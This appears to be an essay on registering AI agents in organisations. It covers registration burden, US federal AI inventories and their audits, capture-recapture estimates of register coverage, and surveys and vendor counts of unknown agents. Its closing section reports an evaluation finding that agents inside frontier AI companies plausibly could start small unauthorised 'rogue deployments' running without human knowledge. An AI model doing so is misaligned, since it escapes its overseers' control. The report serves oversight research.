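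Others will give up on the agent. Sasse mentions employees who respond to burdensome security by not taking a company laptop or not collaborating with outside organisations. Losing an agent that was barely worth running does little harm, but the form takes just as long for a useful one, and nobody can tell from a falling number of records which kind people have abandoned.

### An invented comparison of two forms

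Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and 100 of them are high-risk because they can change customer data or move money. With a two-hour form, staff spend 600 hours registering 300 agents. If owners of high-risk agents are as likely to register them as other owners are, 30 of the 300 are high-risk.

The company could instead use a five-minute form. Suppose owners register 800 agents this way, which takes 67 hours. If registration is again unrelated to risk, 80 of them are high-risk. The company then asks the owners of those 80 to complete the two-hour form as well, which adds 160 hours. It spends 227 hours instead of 600, and gets more than twice as many records overall and more than twice as many detailed records on high-risk agents.

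This result depends on which 200 agents are missing. In the table, the number of records stays at 800, and only the number of high-risk agents among them changes.

| Procedure and who registers | Records | High-risk agents registered | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour form for all, any owner equally likely | 300 | 30 | 600 |
| Five-minute form, then two hours if high-risk, any owner equally likely | 800 | 80 | 227 |
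| Same, but most owners of high-risk agents stay away | 800 | 20 | 107 |
| Same, but all owners of high-risk agents stay away | 800 | 0 | 67 |

In the last two rows, coverage is still 80%, but the company has lost the benefit that mattered most, because it knows about fewer high-risk agents than it did with the long form. Registration also takes fewer hours, so someone who looked only at coverage and hours would conclude that the new procedure was working better than planned. If the company always examined the riskiest tenth of its register, it would still spend 160 hours on detailed forms, but those forms would be for ordinary agents.

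The two-stage procedure gives owners of high-risk agents a reason not to register. In the second row, the average time per registered agent is 17 minutes, but the owner of an ordinary agent spends five minutes, while the owner of a high-risk agent spends just over two hours and may then face a refusal. The two-hour form could also drive away these owners, and then it would not find 30 high-risk agents either.

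When survey researchers randomly assign people a short or a long questionnaire, the short one generally gets more replies. This supports the direction of the effect in the example but not its size, because people who answer a questionnaire rarely risk losing a tool they depend on. Neither these experiments nor the workplace studies above observed anyone registering an agent, so the figures of 300 and 800 are not based on measurements.

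A company could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning teams the short or the long registration form. It would then have to search both groups' logs and machines for agents, because the number of records alone would not show who had not registered their agents.

### Remedies and the objection that short records are useless

A form that takes five minutes to fill in can cover the names of an owner and a deputy, a sentence about the agent's purpose, where it runs, and which credentials the owner knows it uses. An engineer who finds the right record during an incident can then call somebody who knows more. The usual objection to a short form is that the resulting list is too thin to use, and a reviewer who has to judge whether the agent's access is excessive will need more details. The record is also close to useless if both the owner and the deputy have left.

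A longer form fixes this only if owners know the extra answers and will give them. The shared key would be missing from the developer's two-hour form too. Long forms also encourage the copying and vagueness described above. The objection therefore justifies examining some agents closely rather than asking everyone more questions.

Risk tiers reserve the long form for agents that could do serious harm, but owners usually classify their own agents. If ticking "uses customer data" leads to another two hours of work, some people will not tick it. In the invented example, if the owners of half the 80 high-risk agents underestimated or understated the risk, the company would examine only 40 of them. Where possible, the company should set the tier from the agent permissions it can see. It can also have a security specialist complete the long form in a half-hour conversation with the owner, which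 makes the upper tier less unpleasant and moves some of the work to a department that benefits from the record.

Pre-filled fields reduce the work without shortening the record, because the owner only has to correct what the hosting platform has supplied. But people may confirm whatever they see, even if it is out of date, so the form should leave the owner and purpose fields blank so that somebody has to think about them. For an agent on a laptop, there may be little to pre-fill.

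Pham, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Information Security and People*, concluded from case studies that making compliance easier for users does not necessarily improve it. This fits the four parts of the burden, because a shorter form saves time but does not reduce the fear of refusal.

An amnesty addresses that fear. For a limited period, the company promises not to punish anyone for an agent they declare. The shadow-security interviews offer some indirect support. The chief information security officer of the company studied assured participants that nobody would identify them or follow up, and dozens of employees then described how they got around the rules. But they spoke anonymously, and a register cannot offer anonymity because its records name owners. An amnesty also achieves little if people lose their agents the day after declaring them. The company should therefore also promise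 to keep a declared agent running for, say, three months while someone reviews it, unless it poses an immediate danger. If the company announces a new amnesty every year, people will learn to wait for the next one.

Penalties for unregistered agents can discourage late registration, because people who come forward admit that they broke the rule. A company can avoid this by penalising only people who ignore a direct request to register. Penalties may also fail to deter. Kirlappos and his colleagues point out that an organisation cannot discipline everyone when most people break a rule, and that sanctions it does not enforce do not deter people. Canale and Soulis take a gentler approach than punishment. Their detection software shows the user a notice and records that the user acknowledged it, without blocking the agent. The notice could include a link to a five-minute registration form. They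 tested the software on synthetic agents on one workstation, so it is unknown how employees would react.

Granting access only on registration changes the owner's incentives most. The company issues an agent its own credential when somebody registers it, so the owner gets something useful in return for filling in the form. A paper from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, argues more generally that regulators can complement detection and punishment by changing the "choice architecture" of compliance, meaning the way people encounter their options. A company could make a change of this kind by putting the registration questions on the page where developers request credentials. Tying credentials to registration also allows the company to enforce reviews, because it can let a credential expire if the owner does not confirm the record.

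This works only if the official credential is easier to get than a borrowed one. A developer who is already logged in can lend her session to an agent in seconds, and she will do that rather than wait weeks for approval. The company could instead issue a credential with narrow, read-only access as soon as somebody submits the short form, and require a review only for wider access. Even that would not get the coding agent on the developer's laptop registered, because it already has her session.

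## What compulsory AI inventories have achieved

An organisation that cannot persuade people to register can make registration compulsory. The United States has the longest public record of the results, because its federal agencies must publish lists of their uses of AI, called AI use case inventories. These inventories cover uses rather than agents, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked several of them, so they are better evidence than a vendor's description of its own register.

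### The duty and its exceptions

An executive order introduced the inventory requirement in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act requires inventories only through 2027, but GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* notes that instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, set no end date.

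OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. Agencies must list use cases that are in development, being piloted or in operation, and must keep a retired use case on the list for one more year. They should include anything they are unsure about.

The reporting requirement has large exceptions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, although the Defense Department tracks some of its AI. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities there. Other agencies can leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. They can also withhold a use from the public list where disclosure law allows it, but OMB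 does not let them do so to avoid embarrassment.

Federal AI inventories, much like company registers, depend on reports from the people who run each system. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, the business unit responsible for an AI use submits an entry once its managers approve resources for it, and should update the entry at least once a year. A small governance team maintains the list, and the Treasury publishes the part that can be released.

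The reporting rules have changed several times. Agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. The Biden administration asked for extra details on any use that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Since 2025 the extra questions have applied to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. OMB also decided that listing every use of ordinary commercial software was impractical, so it drew up a list of 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings and generating code. An agency can report each of these once for all its offices, unless a particular use is high-impact.

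### What auditors found in the entries

The first broad audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 civilian agencies and their inventories for fiscal 2022. Three agencies reported no uses of AI, and the other 20 reported about 1,200 in total. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on every use they listed. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that omitted the stage of development, and two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

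"Comprehensive" here describes only the entries that an agency submitted, so an agency that listed three uses in full and forgot thirty could still have been one of the five. GAO told the other 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but their first attempts were not always enough. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, and the auditors found that gaps remained.

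A later audit looked inside one agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 126 active uses in the IRS's internal inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the public could have seen at most 61. The auditors found at least one problem in 62 entries:

| Problem in the IRS inventory | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| No expected benefit stated | Over 25% |
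| No status or stage of development | Nearly 10% |
| Some of the business units involved left out | At least 10% |

Some of this was deliberate. The governance team had lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and had suspended its quality reviews, which required meetings with each owner. It accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. These entries are similar to the five-minute form in the invented comparison of two forms, although the IRS accepted them because it lacked staff.

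GAO recommended better quality controls and suggested that the IRS could require owners to complete key fields when they first submit an entry. Requiring them to state whether the system is in operation would add little work, since any owner can answer that immediately. A statement of expected benefits takes longer to write, and requiring one might lead some owners not to submit an entry at all.

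Federal agencies often leave the most important questions blank. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies omitted some of the required information on how they were reducing the risks for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. The invented comparison assumed that every owner asked to complete the long form would do so. The federal record suggests that somebody has to chase the answers to a second, longer set of questions, even when it is compulsory and covers only a few hundred uses.

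Agencies also interpret the risk category differently. Brookings reports that, within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled its uses high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the sole basis for action. Among uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept a high-risk label under the new definition and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these changes may be correct under the narrower definition, but the agency that removed each label would also have had to do the extra work if the label had stayed.

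### Uses missing from the list

The IRS auditors also found AI uses that were missing from the inventory. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the contract said they had not known the company was using AI. Others were contracted tools that gather online information for criminal investigations. The officials running these tools knew about the inventory but did not realise it covered contracted tools, and some feared that an entry would reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. They later planned to submit seven more uses.

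In May 2025, procurement officials at the IRS said they had not tried to review all of the agency's existing contracts for AI. They had run some keyword searches, but one official said the agency had still not examined thousands of contracting documents. Keyword searches can also miss a contract that specifies the result the agency wants but not the technology that produces it. Procurement records can help find agents that a company has paid for, but they will not reveal an agent that an employee downloaded for free.

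The IRS added many AI uses to its inventory late. It began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats but did not list the system until June 2025. The agency first published a list, of ten uses, in August 2022. GAO counted 43 others that the agency had started before then but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. If no others were missing, the first list held ten of 53 uses, or 19%. That share does not measure failure alone, because some of the 43 may have been exempt from publication and the requirements changed in the meantime. It still shows how incomplete a first list can be, and nobody could have calculated it from the list alone.

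The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides loans and advice to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 to 2024. GAO records a different explanation for each period.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but officials believed the agency had no AI uses to report for 2021 to 2023. Officials said they had missed the tool because they had asked only within the office of the chief information officer. According to MeriTalk, SBA officials had told the Government Accountability Office in an earlier review that the agency had never had any AI use cases, although its press releases had described its use of AI.

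The SBA then introduced a central submission form, and by 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses of AI. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December of that year, but did not. Officials could not explain why, or determine whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the procedure or the main decisions.

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its uses of AI for a review. It did not publish an inventory until 12 March 2026, and that inventory listed seven uses with operational dates in 2025. Officials told the auditors that all seven were still in early development and had no end users, so the entries were misleading about what was running.

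The SBA had a legal duty throughout, but it had not documented who was responsible for meeting it. GAO recommended written procedures and defined roles, and the SBA agreed. The equivalent for a company is to name someone to run the register, name a deputy, and ask every department to list its agents. Officials had previously reported no AI uses, but the central form produced a list of 21, the clearest sign in these audits that asking more widely finds more.

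### What a rising count means

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the combined 2025 inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, contained 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the total was 105% higher than the 1,757 uses reported for 2024.

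Others report an increase of nearly 70% from the same inventory because they use a higher total for 2024. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts it at 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The lower figure is probably an earlier and less complete count, since Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies in *AI in Action* in January 2025.

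One agency accounts for over a quarter of the increase from the higher total. The space agency NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the increase falls to about half:

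| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower total for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Higher total for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Higher total, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

Brookings attributes some of the 51% growth to clearer reporting instructions and some to a real expansion in AI use, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. NASA's figures show how unreliable the totals are as a measure of use. It had one of the two largest inventories in GAO's fiscal 2022 data, then disclosed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025.

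Start dates give a better measure of growth than inventory totals. The IRS's count of AI uses rose more than twelvefold, from ten in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. But 42 of those 126 uses had started before June 2022, so by start date the number only tripled. If other uses ended in between, the true growth was smaller still. A company can make the same correction if it records when each agent began work as well as when it was registered. Otherwise, it could mistake the discovery of old agents for growth in new ones.

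The count also depends on what an agency treats as one use. The IRS had a single entry for a tool that selects tax returns for audit in three different settings, and another for two separate programming tools. GAO wanted the IRS to split both entries so that it could judge the risks and benefits of each use. IRS officials disagreed, because the tools in each entry served a common goal. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages as uses of AI, sometimes more than once, while others left them out.

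The inventories have nevertheless been useful to people outside the teams that filled them in. Auditors used the IRS inventory to identify at least six similar uses of AI for extracting data from paper tax forms, in five business units. One unit said it might have saved time and money if it had known about another unit's tool for analysing the same tax form. The saving is hypothetical, because the unit started its own tool before the inventory existed, but it would have benefited the staff who fill in entries. A company could give its staff the same benefit by letting them search the register before they build an agent.

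### Banks and the European Union

In 2011 guidance, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked each bank to put someone in charge of a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. A model in this sense is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a program that predicts whether a borrower will default.

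Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to record each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of its validation (checks that it works as intended). If a variation of a model needed its own validation, the bank was to list it separately and link it to the other versions, much as agents with different access need separate records. The guidance gives no evidence of how complete banks' inventories became.

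The EU's AI Act places most of the duty to register on the providers of AI systems. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, generally has to enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market. Providers must also register systems that fall within a high-risk area but that they consider exempt. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but private companies that only use them generally need not.

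The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop this last requirement because it considered the burden disproportionate. The argument has some force, since providers believe these systems pose little risk. But without an entry, outsiders would find it harder to spot a provider that had wrongly exempted itself. The proposal was the Commission's opening position in the negotiations that led to the amended Act of 2026, not the amended law.

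The developer's coding agent would not appear in the EU database with or without that requirement, because finding faults in a sales report is not a high-risk use under the Act. A company could meet all its registration duties and still have hundreds of agents that are not on any official list.

### What a list of uses misses about agents

If the developer worked for a US federal agency, the agency could cover her agent, her colleagues' copies and every other coding assistant in a single line of its inventory, because code generation is one of the 20 common uses. The Department of Energy says it also publishes estimated numbers of licences for each category. These indicate how many people might be using a product, but not how many agents each person runs. A home-made script would not add to the count, because it needs no licence of its own.

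A separate entry would not help much more. OMB asks what problem the AI should solve, what it produces, who supplied it, whether it involves personal data held by the agency and whether the system has security authorisation. It does not ask which credentials the AI uses, what it can change, which tools it can call or how many copies are running. An engineer who saw the report's service account in the database log could search the whole inventory and find nothing that connected the account to the coding agent.

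No one can work out the number of agents from the number of uses, either. One agent might sort an official's email, summarise reports and book travel, which OMB lists as three separate common uses, but a single use such as answering taxpayers' questions might involve dozens of agents with different access. The 3,611 federal uses could therefore represent far more or far fewer than 3,611 agents.

Annual inventories can also miss short-lived agents. Agencies may update their public lists at any time but are required to do so only once a year, and an employee can create an agent in February and delete it in March. A retired use stays on the list for a year only if the agency had previously reported it. An agent created and deleted between two inventories might have copied data or left behind a working key without appearing in either.

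A list of uses is still the right place to ask whether an organisation should use AI for a particular purpose at all. An agent register can link to that list by recording which use each agent serves. A reviewer who finds a listed use with no agents, or an agent with no listed use, can then ask its owner why.

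## Measuring how complete a register is

A company can easily count the records in its agent register, but to calculate coverage it also needs the number of agents in use. If it had a full list of those, its register would already be complete. The auditors of the federal inventories had the same difficulty, because they could check the entries an agency had submitted far more easily than they could find the uses it had left out. A company therefore has to estimate the total, which it can do by comparing the register with a second list compiled by a different method.

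### Coverage by number, coverage by risk, and accuracy

Coverage by number counts every agent equally, so it can be high even when most high-risk agents are unregistered. In one outcome of the earlier comparison of two forms, coverage was 80% (800 of 1,000 agents), but the company had registered only 20 of its 100 high-risk agents.

Weighted coverage counts agents more heavily if they could do more harm. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary agents and 100 high-risk ones, and has registered 780 of the ordinary agents and 20 of the high-risk ones. Its unweighted coverage is 80%. If each high-risk agent counts as 20 ordinary ones, all the company's agents are worth 2,900 points (900 + 100 × 20) and the registered ones are worth 1,180 (780 + 20 × 20), so weighted coverage is 41%. If 80 of the 800 registered agents had been high-risk, coverage would have been 80% on both measures.

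The weight of 20 is a judgement. With a weight of 100, the same register has a weighted coverage of 26%, and a manager who disliked that figure could argue for a lower weight. Reporting each risk tier separately is more informative. Here, the register covers 87% of ordinary agents and 20% of high-risk ones.

Assigning a risk tier to an agent requires knowing what it can do. In an interview for *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), Andrew Obadiaru, head of security at the testing firm Cobalt, advised companies to identify their agents first and then map them to their effective permissions. Effective permissions cover everything an agent can reach in practice. If a developer's coding agent finds a shared key to a database, for example, they include that database. A company cannot map the permissions of agents it has not found, so the risk tiers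 of the missing agents are also estimates.

Accuracy concerns only the records already in the register. An organisation with 300 records can measure it by checking 50 of them, chosen at random, against the agents themselves. If ten describe agents that no longer exist, about 60 of the 300 probably do. Accuracy is worth reporting separately for each field, because a missing credential can add hours to an investigation, while an outdated description may not matter.

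### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and look for marks. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it works in the same way with two lists of agents:

total = (first list × second list) / overlap

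Suppose a company has 300 agents in its register. A scan of its machines and logs finds 400 agents, of which 120 are also in the register. The estimate is

300 × 400 / 120 = 1,000 agents

The scan found 120 of the 300 registered agents, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding unregistered agents, the 400 agents it found in all are 40% of the total, so the total is 1,000. The register would then cover 300 of 1,000 agents, or 30%. The two lists together contain 580 different agents (300 + 400 − 120), which would leave about 420 on neither list.

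The company can also get the 30% without estimating the total, by treating the scan as a sample of all its agents. Of the 400 agents in the scan, 120 have a record.

The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction, which statisticians commonly use instead, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

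(301 × 401) / 121 − 1 ≈ 997 agents

The correction makes little difference here, but for a small department with lists of 15 and 20 agents and three agents on both, it lowers the estimate from 100 to 83.

Chance also affects which agents appear on both lists. The usual 95% interval around the corrected estimate is about 880 to 1,110 agents, which puts coverage between 27% and 34%. That is precise enough for most decisions, but the interval covers only chance error and is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold, which they often don't for agents.

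### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

The formula assumes that the scan is as likely to find an unregistered agent as a registered one. In practice, the same agents tend to be missing from both the register and the scan results. For example, an agent that somebody runs on a laptop under their own account lacks the automatic record and the separate name in the logs that an agent on a hosting platform may have.

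The table shows an invented company with 1,000 agents and lists of the same length as before. Half of its agents run on hosting platforms, where both lists are fairly good, and half run on laptops, where both are poor.

| | Hosting platforms | Laptops | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| In the register | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Found by the scan | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| On both lists | 175 | 5 | 180 |
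| Two-list estimate | 500 | 500 | 667 |

If the company puts all its agents into one calculation, it gets a total of 667 and coverage of 45%, when the true coverage is 30%. The overlap is larger than in the first example because both lists are more likely to include hosted agents. Separate estimates for the two groups add up to the correct total, but the estimate for laptops depends on only five matches. It would have been 833 with three matches and 357 with seven.

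Separate estimates do not help with agents that neither method could find. If the company in the first example had another 500 such agents, the formula would still give 1,000, but true coverage would be 20%. Such agents may be common. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, on behalf of Aembit, which sells identity software, found that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly distinguish what people do from what agents do. In those organisations, a list compiled from logs could easily miss an unregistered agent with a borrowed identity.

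Mismatched names cause the opposite error. A register might list an agent as "Sales report helper", while the scan lists the same agent by its product name and the number of a laptop. If the company fails to match 30 of the 120 agents on both lists, the overlap falls to 90 and the estimated total rises to 1,333. Matching on the owner, the machine and the credential as well as the name would identify more of these pairs. However, matching too loosely would pair different agents and make the estimated total too low.

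Outdated records and scan errors also distort the result. Laptop scans, for example, can wrongly flag other programs as agents. The table starts from the same lists of 300 and 400, with an overlap of 120, and introduces one error at a time.

| Error | True total | Estimated total | True coverage | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents on both lists are not matched | 1,000 | 1,333 | 30% | 23% |
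| 60 records describe agents that no longer exist | 800 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 80 of the scan's results are not agents | 800 | 1,000 | 38% | 30% |

Outdated records inflate the total but do not distort estimated coverage, because the scan does not find agents that no longer exist. A company that mainly wants to know its coverage should therefore clean up the scan's results and match them carefully, and can leave the old records for later.

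Both lists must also count the same thing. The developer and her two colleagues had three configured agents running in five windows. If the register counts configurations and the scan counts running copies, at least two of the scan's five results will have no match, even if all three agents have records.

The formula also works only if neither list is used to build the other. At a demonstration Columbus describes, software from the security company CrowdStrike found an engineer's agent and enrolled it in CrowdStrike's identity service without human involvement. This saves work, but if a company builds its register this way, every agent the scan finds will have a record, so the formula will give coverage of 100% however many agents the scan misses. To avoid this, a company can save a copy of the register before the scan and compare the results with that copy. The two lists should also date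 from the same week or so, because agents come and go quickly.

The register and the scan must be able to find the same agents. If the register fills up automatically from a cloud platform and the scan covers only laptops, the overlap will be close to zero and the estimated total will be far too high. A third list, such as invoices for language model use, can help show whether two of the lists favour the same agents, but it can't reveal agents missing from all three.

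### Checking the estimate with a random audit

A company can look for agents missing from its register by thoroughly examining a few randomly chosen teams. An auditor goes through each team's machines, scripts, keys and bills with the people who use them.

Suppose the company in the first example has 200 teams and audits 20 of them. Together, these teams have 30 agents in the register and 40 in the scan, with 12 on both lists. Each count is a tenth of the company-wide figure. The two-list method predicts another 42 agents on neither list, for a total of 100. If the auditors find 72 on neither list, the total is 130. That suggests the whole company has about 1,300 agents and the register covers 23% of them.

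Random selection matters because managers would otherwise send the auditors to the teams they already suspect, and multiplying those results by ten would exaggerate the total. Even a random sample of 20 teams can mislead, because the number of agents varies so much between teams. A single group of developers with 50 agents would account for more than a third of the 130. Sampling development teams separately from teams such as finance and personnel would be better.

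The auditors should use a copy of the register from before the audit is announced, since some teams will then hurry to register their agents and others will switch them off. The auditors will also miss some agents, particularly if staff expect to lose any they reveal, so the count is a minimum. A promise to keep declared agents running during a review, like the one suggested for an amnesty, would probably make the count more accurate.

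### What the surveys asked

None of the widely quoted figures on unknown agents comes from this kind of comparison. Some come from surveys of managers and security staff, who can report what they believe about their organisation's agents or which agents they remember finding.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents. Its online survey in January received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

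The respondents' answers were narrower than the headline. Of those surveyed, 82% said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. The organisations may since have registered or removed those agents. A week later, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) described the finding as at least one unknown "AI agent or workflow", which could include automation that many companies would not call an agent.

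The 82% figure does not measure coverage, because it includes both companies that discovered one unknown agent among a thousand and companies that discovered nine hundred. It also depends on how hard organisations look. A security team that never searches for agents can truthfully answer that it has discovered none, so if more companies bought discovery software, the figure would probably rise even if coverage were improving.

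The same survey found that 68% claimed high visibility into their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the respondents claimed high visibility and also reported a discovery. The Alliance sees this as a mismatch between perception and reality. That may be true of many respondents, but a team with good tools would also discover agents and feel confident. The Alliance draws a more useful distinction between knowing enough about agents to run them from day to day and being confident that every one is identified. An organisation could honestly claim the first without the second.

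The survey is more useful for deciding where to search. Respondents most often found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Online business software with built-in automation was named by 40%, as were workflows that developers had created. An audit that looked only at the company's official agent platforms would miss many of these agents.

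For *AI in motion* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value and the Dubai Future Foundation surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries who were responsible for AI strategy, delivery or governance. In the survey, conducted in late 2025 and early 2026, 18% said their organisation maintained an inventory of its AI.

IBM describes that inventory as "complete" in its summary and "current" in the main text, and does not give the wording of the question. A company can update its list every day and still leave out most of its AI, and a complete list made in January can be out of date by March. Executives can know whether somebody updates the list, but to know whether it is complete they need to have tested it against another source. Some of the 18% may therefore be wrong, and some of the other 82% may have fairly good lists that they were too cautious to call complete.

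These inventories also cover more than agents. IBM's wider analysis of AI assets includes models, assistants and workflows, and a company with a good list of its agents could still have a poor list of its models. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*, which announced the software company Dataiku's product for finding agents, used IBM's figure to support it. By then the two wordings had merged into the claim that fewer than one in five companies kept a "complete, current inventory" of their AI systems. A reader could easily take this as a finding about agents, even though the article said "AI systems".

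IBM sells software and consulting for managing AI, and the survey report recommends the kind of coordinated platform IBM offers, which is a reason for caution about the claimed benefits of such platforms. This conflict of interest matters less for the 18% figure, which is at least consistent with another result in the survey, that only 27% of organisations know where their AI is in use.

People also seem unsure what counts as an agent. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, 58% of organisations estimated they had between one and 100 agents. The Alliance said the estimates reflected confusion over what an autonomous agent is.

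### What vendors found at their customers

Software that searches for agents has produced much larger totals. Columbus reports that a Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents on its laptops, desktops and servers, though it had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president opened his keynote with this gap when he introduced the company's product for securing agents.

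The ratio of 300 approved agents to 18,000 found, 1.7%, does not measure the customer's coverage, because approval is different from registration and the two numbers may not use the same unit. The agents found included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, coding tools that thousands of employees might install. If 6,000 people each had all three, a scan could report 18,000 agents from only three products. The 300 could be products, configurations or individual installations, and a single approval might cover thousands of copies. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI.

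Other CrowdStrike figures also show how much a count depends on what is being counted. The company says its software detects more than 1,800 different AI applications at its customers and nearly 160 million instances of them, or about 89,000 instances per application. It does not limit either number to agents. In a briefing for investors, CrowdStrike also put the number of agents at roughly 90 per employee, citing outside research that it did not identify. At that ratio, the Fortune 500 customer with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, which is remarkably few for a company in that group. Either this customer is very unusual or the two figures count different things.

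It is also unclear how many of the 18,000 agents were doing anything. Columbus describes them as active, but CrowdStrike says the product's inventory contains "every running and dormant agent" on Windows and macOS. Dormant agents belong in the register, but they should not be used as evidence of how much work agents do.

The subtraction that leaves 17,700 is valid only if the scan found all 300 approved agents. If the customer had published the overlap, readers could have estimated how many agents the scan missed. If both numbers use the same unit and the scan found only 150 of the 300, for example, it would be finding half of all agents, and the total would be about 36,000.

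In the other well-known case, Owkin, a biotechnology company that runs hundreds of agents, tried out software from Geordie AI, a London start-up that sells a security platform for agents. Geordie's chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, that the trial had revealed three times more agents than Owkin had realised it was running.

Geordie AI has described the baseline for its 327% figure in different ways. In its case study, the company reports finding 327% more agents "than expected" and says that Owkin had no inventory of its agents in production. But its chief executive, Comfort (2026), wrote in *Geordie AI Raises $30M Series A as Enterprises Race to Govern Autonomous* that the software found 327% more than "existing inventories had captured". The figure gives some indication of an inventory's coverage if one existed, but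 if the baseline was only somebody's expectation, it shows how far off that guess was.

The percentage is also ambiguous. If Owkin had known of 100 agents, finding 327% more would bring the total to 427, so it would have known of about 23% of them. But "three times more" often means three times as many, which would make the share 33%. Geordie has not published the two totals, and the only exact number of agents in the case study is the 40 that shared one security weakness.

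Companies with unusually large gaps also make better advertisements, so a customer whose register was 90% complete would be unlikely to appear in a keynote or case study. The two cases are believable evidence that some companies have far more agents than they thought, but they don't show what is typical. A vendor could provide much better evidence by publishing results for all its customers, including the size of both lists, their overlap and the unit counted.

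### Agents inside AI companies

The companies that develop the most advanced models also run many agents themselves. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at once on one of its internal platforms. This is a count of running copies, like the five windows in the coding example. To calculate coverage, a reader would also need to know how many of those copies can be traced to a record and how many agents run elsewhere in the company.

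A platform can count the agents it starts, but it is harder to count agents that no person chose to start. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information on how they used and monitored AI.

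METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust to the companies' countermeasures. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months, so its conclusion about agents of early 2026 may already be out of date.

The agents in a rogue deployment would be unregistered and unapproved, and no employee could declare them, however quick registration was. A developer would have to find them by monitoring what its agents do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

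The assessment was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. Participants could also redact confidential information. METR stands by its conclusions and says the redactions it did not mention were unimportant to those conclusions. But METR was assessing the risk from agents and was not trying to measure what share of its agents each company could account for.

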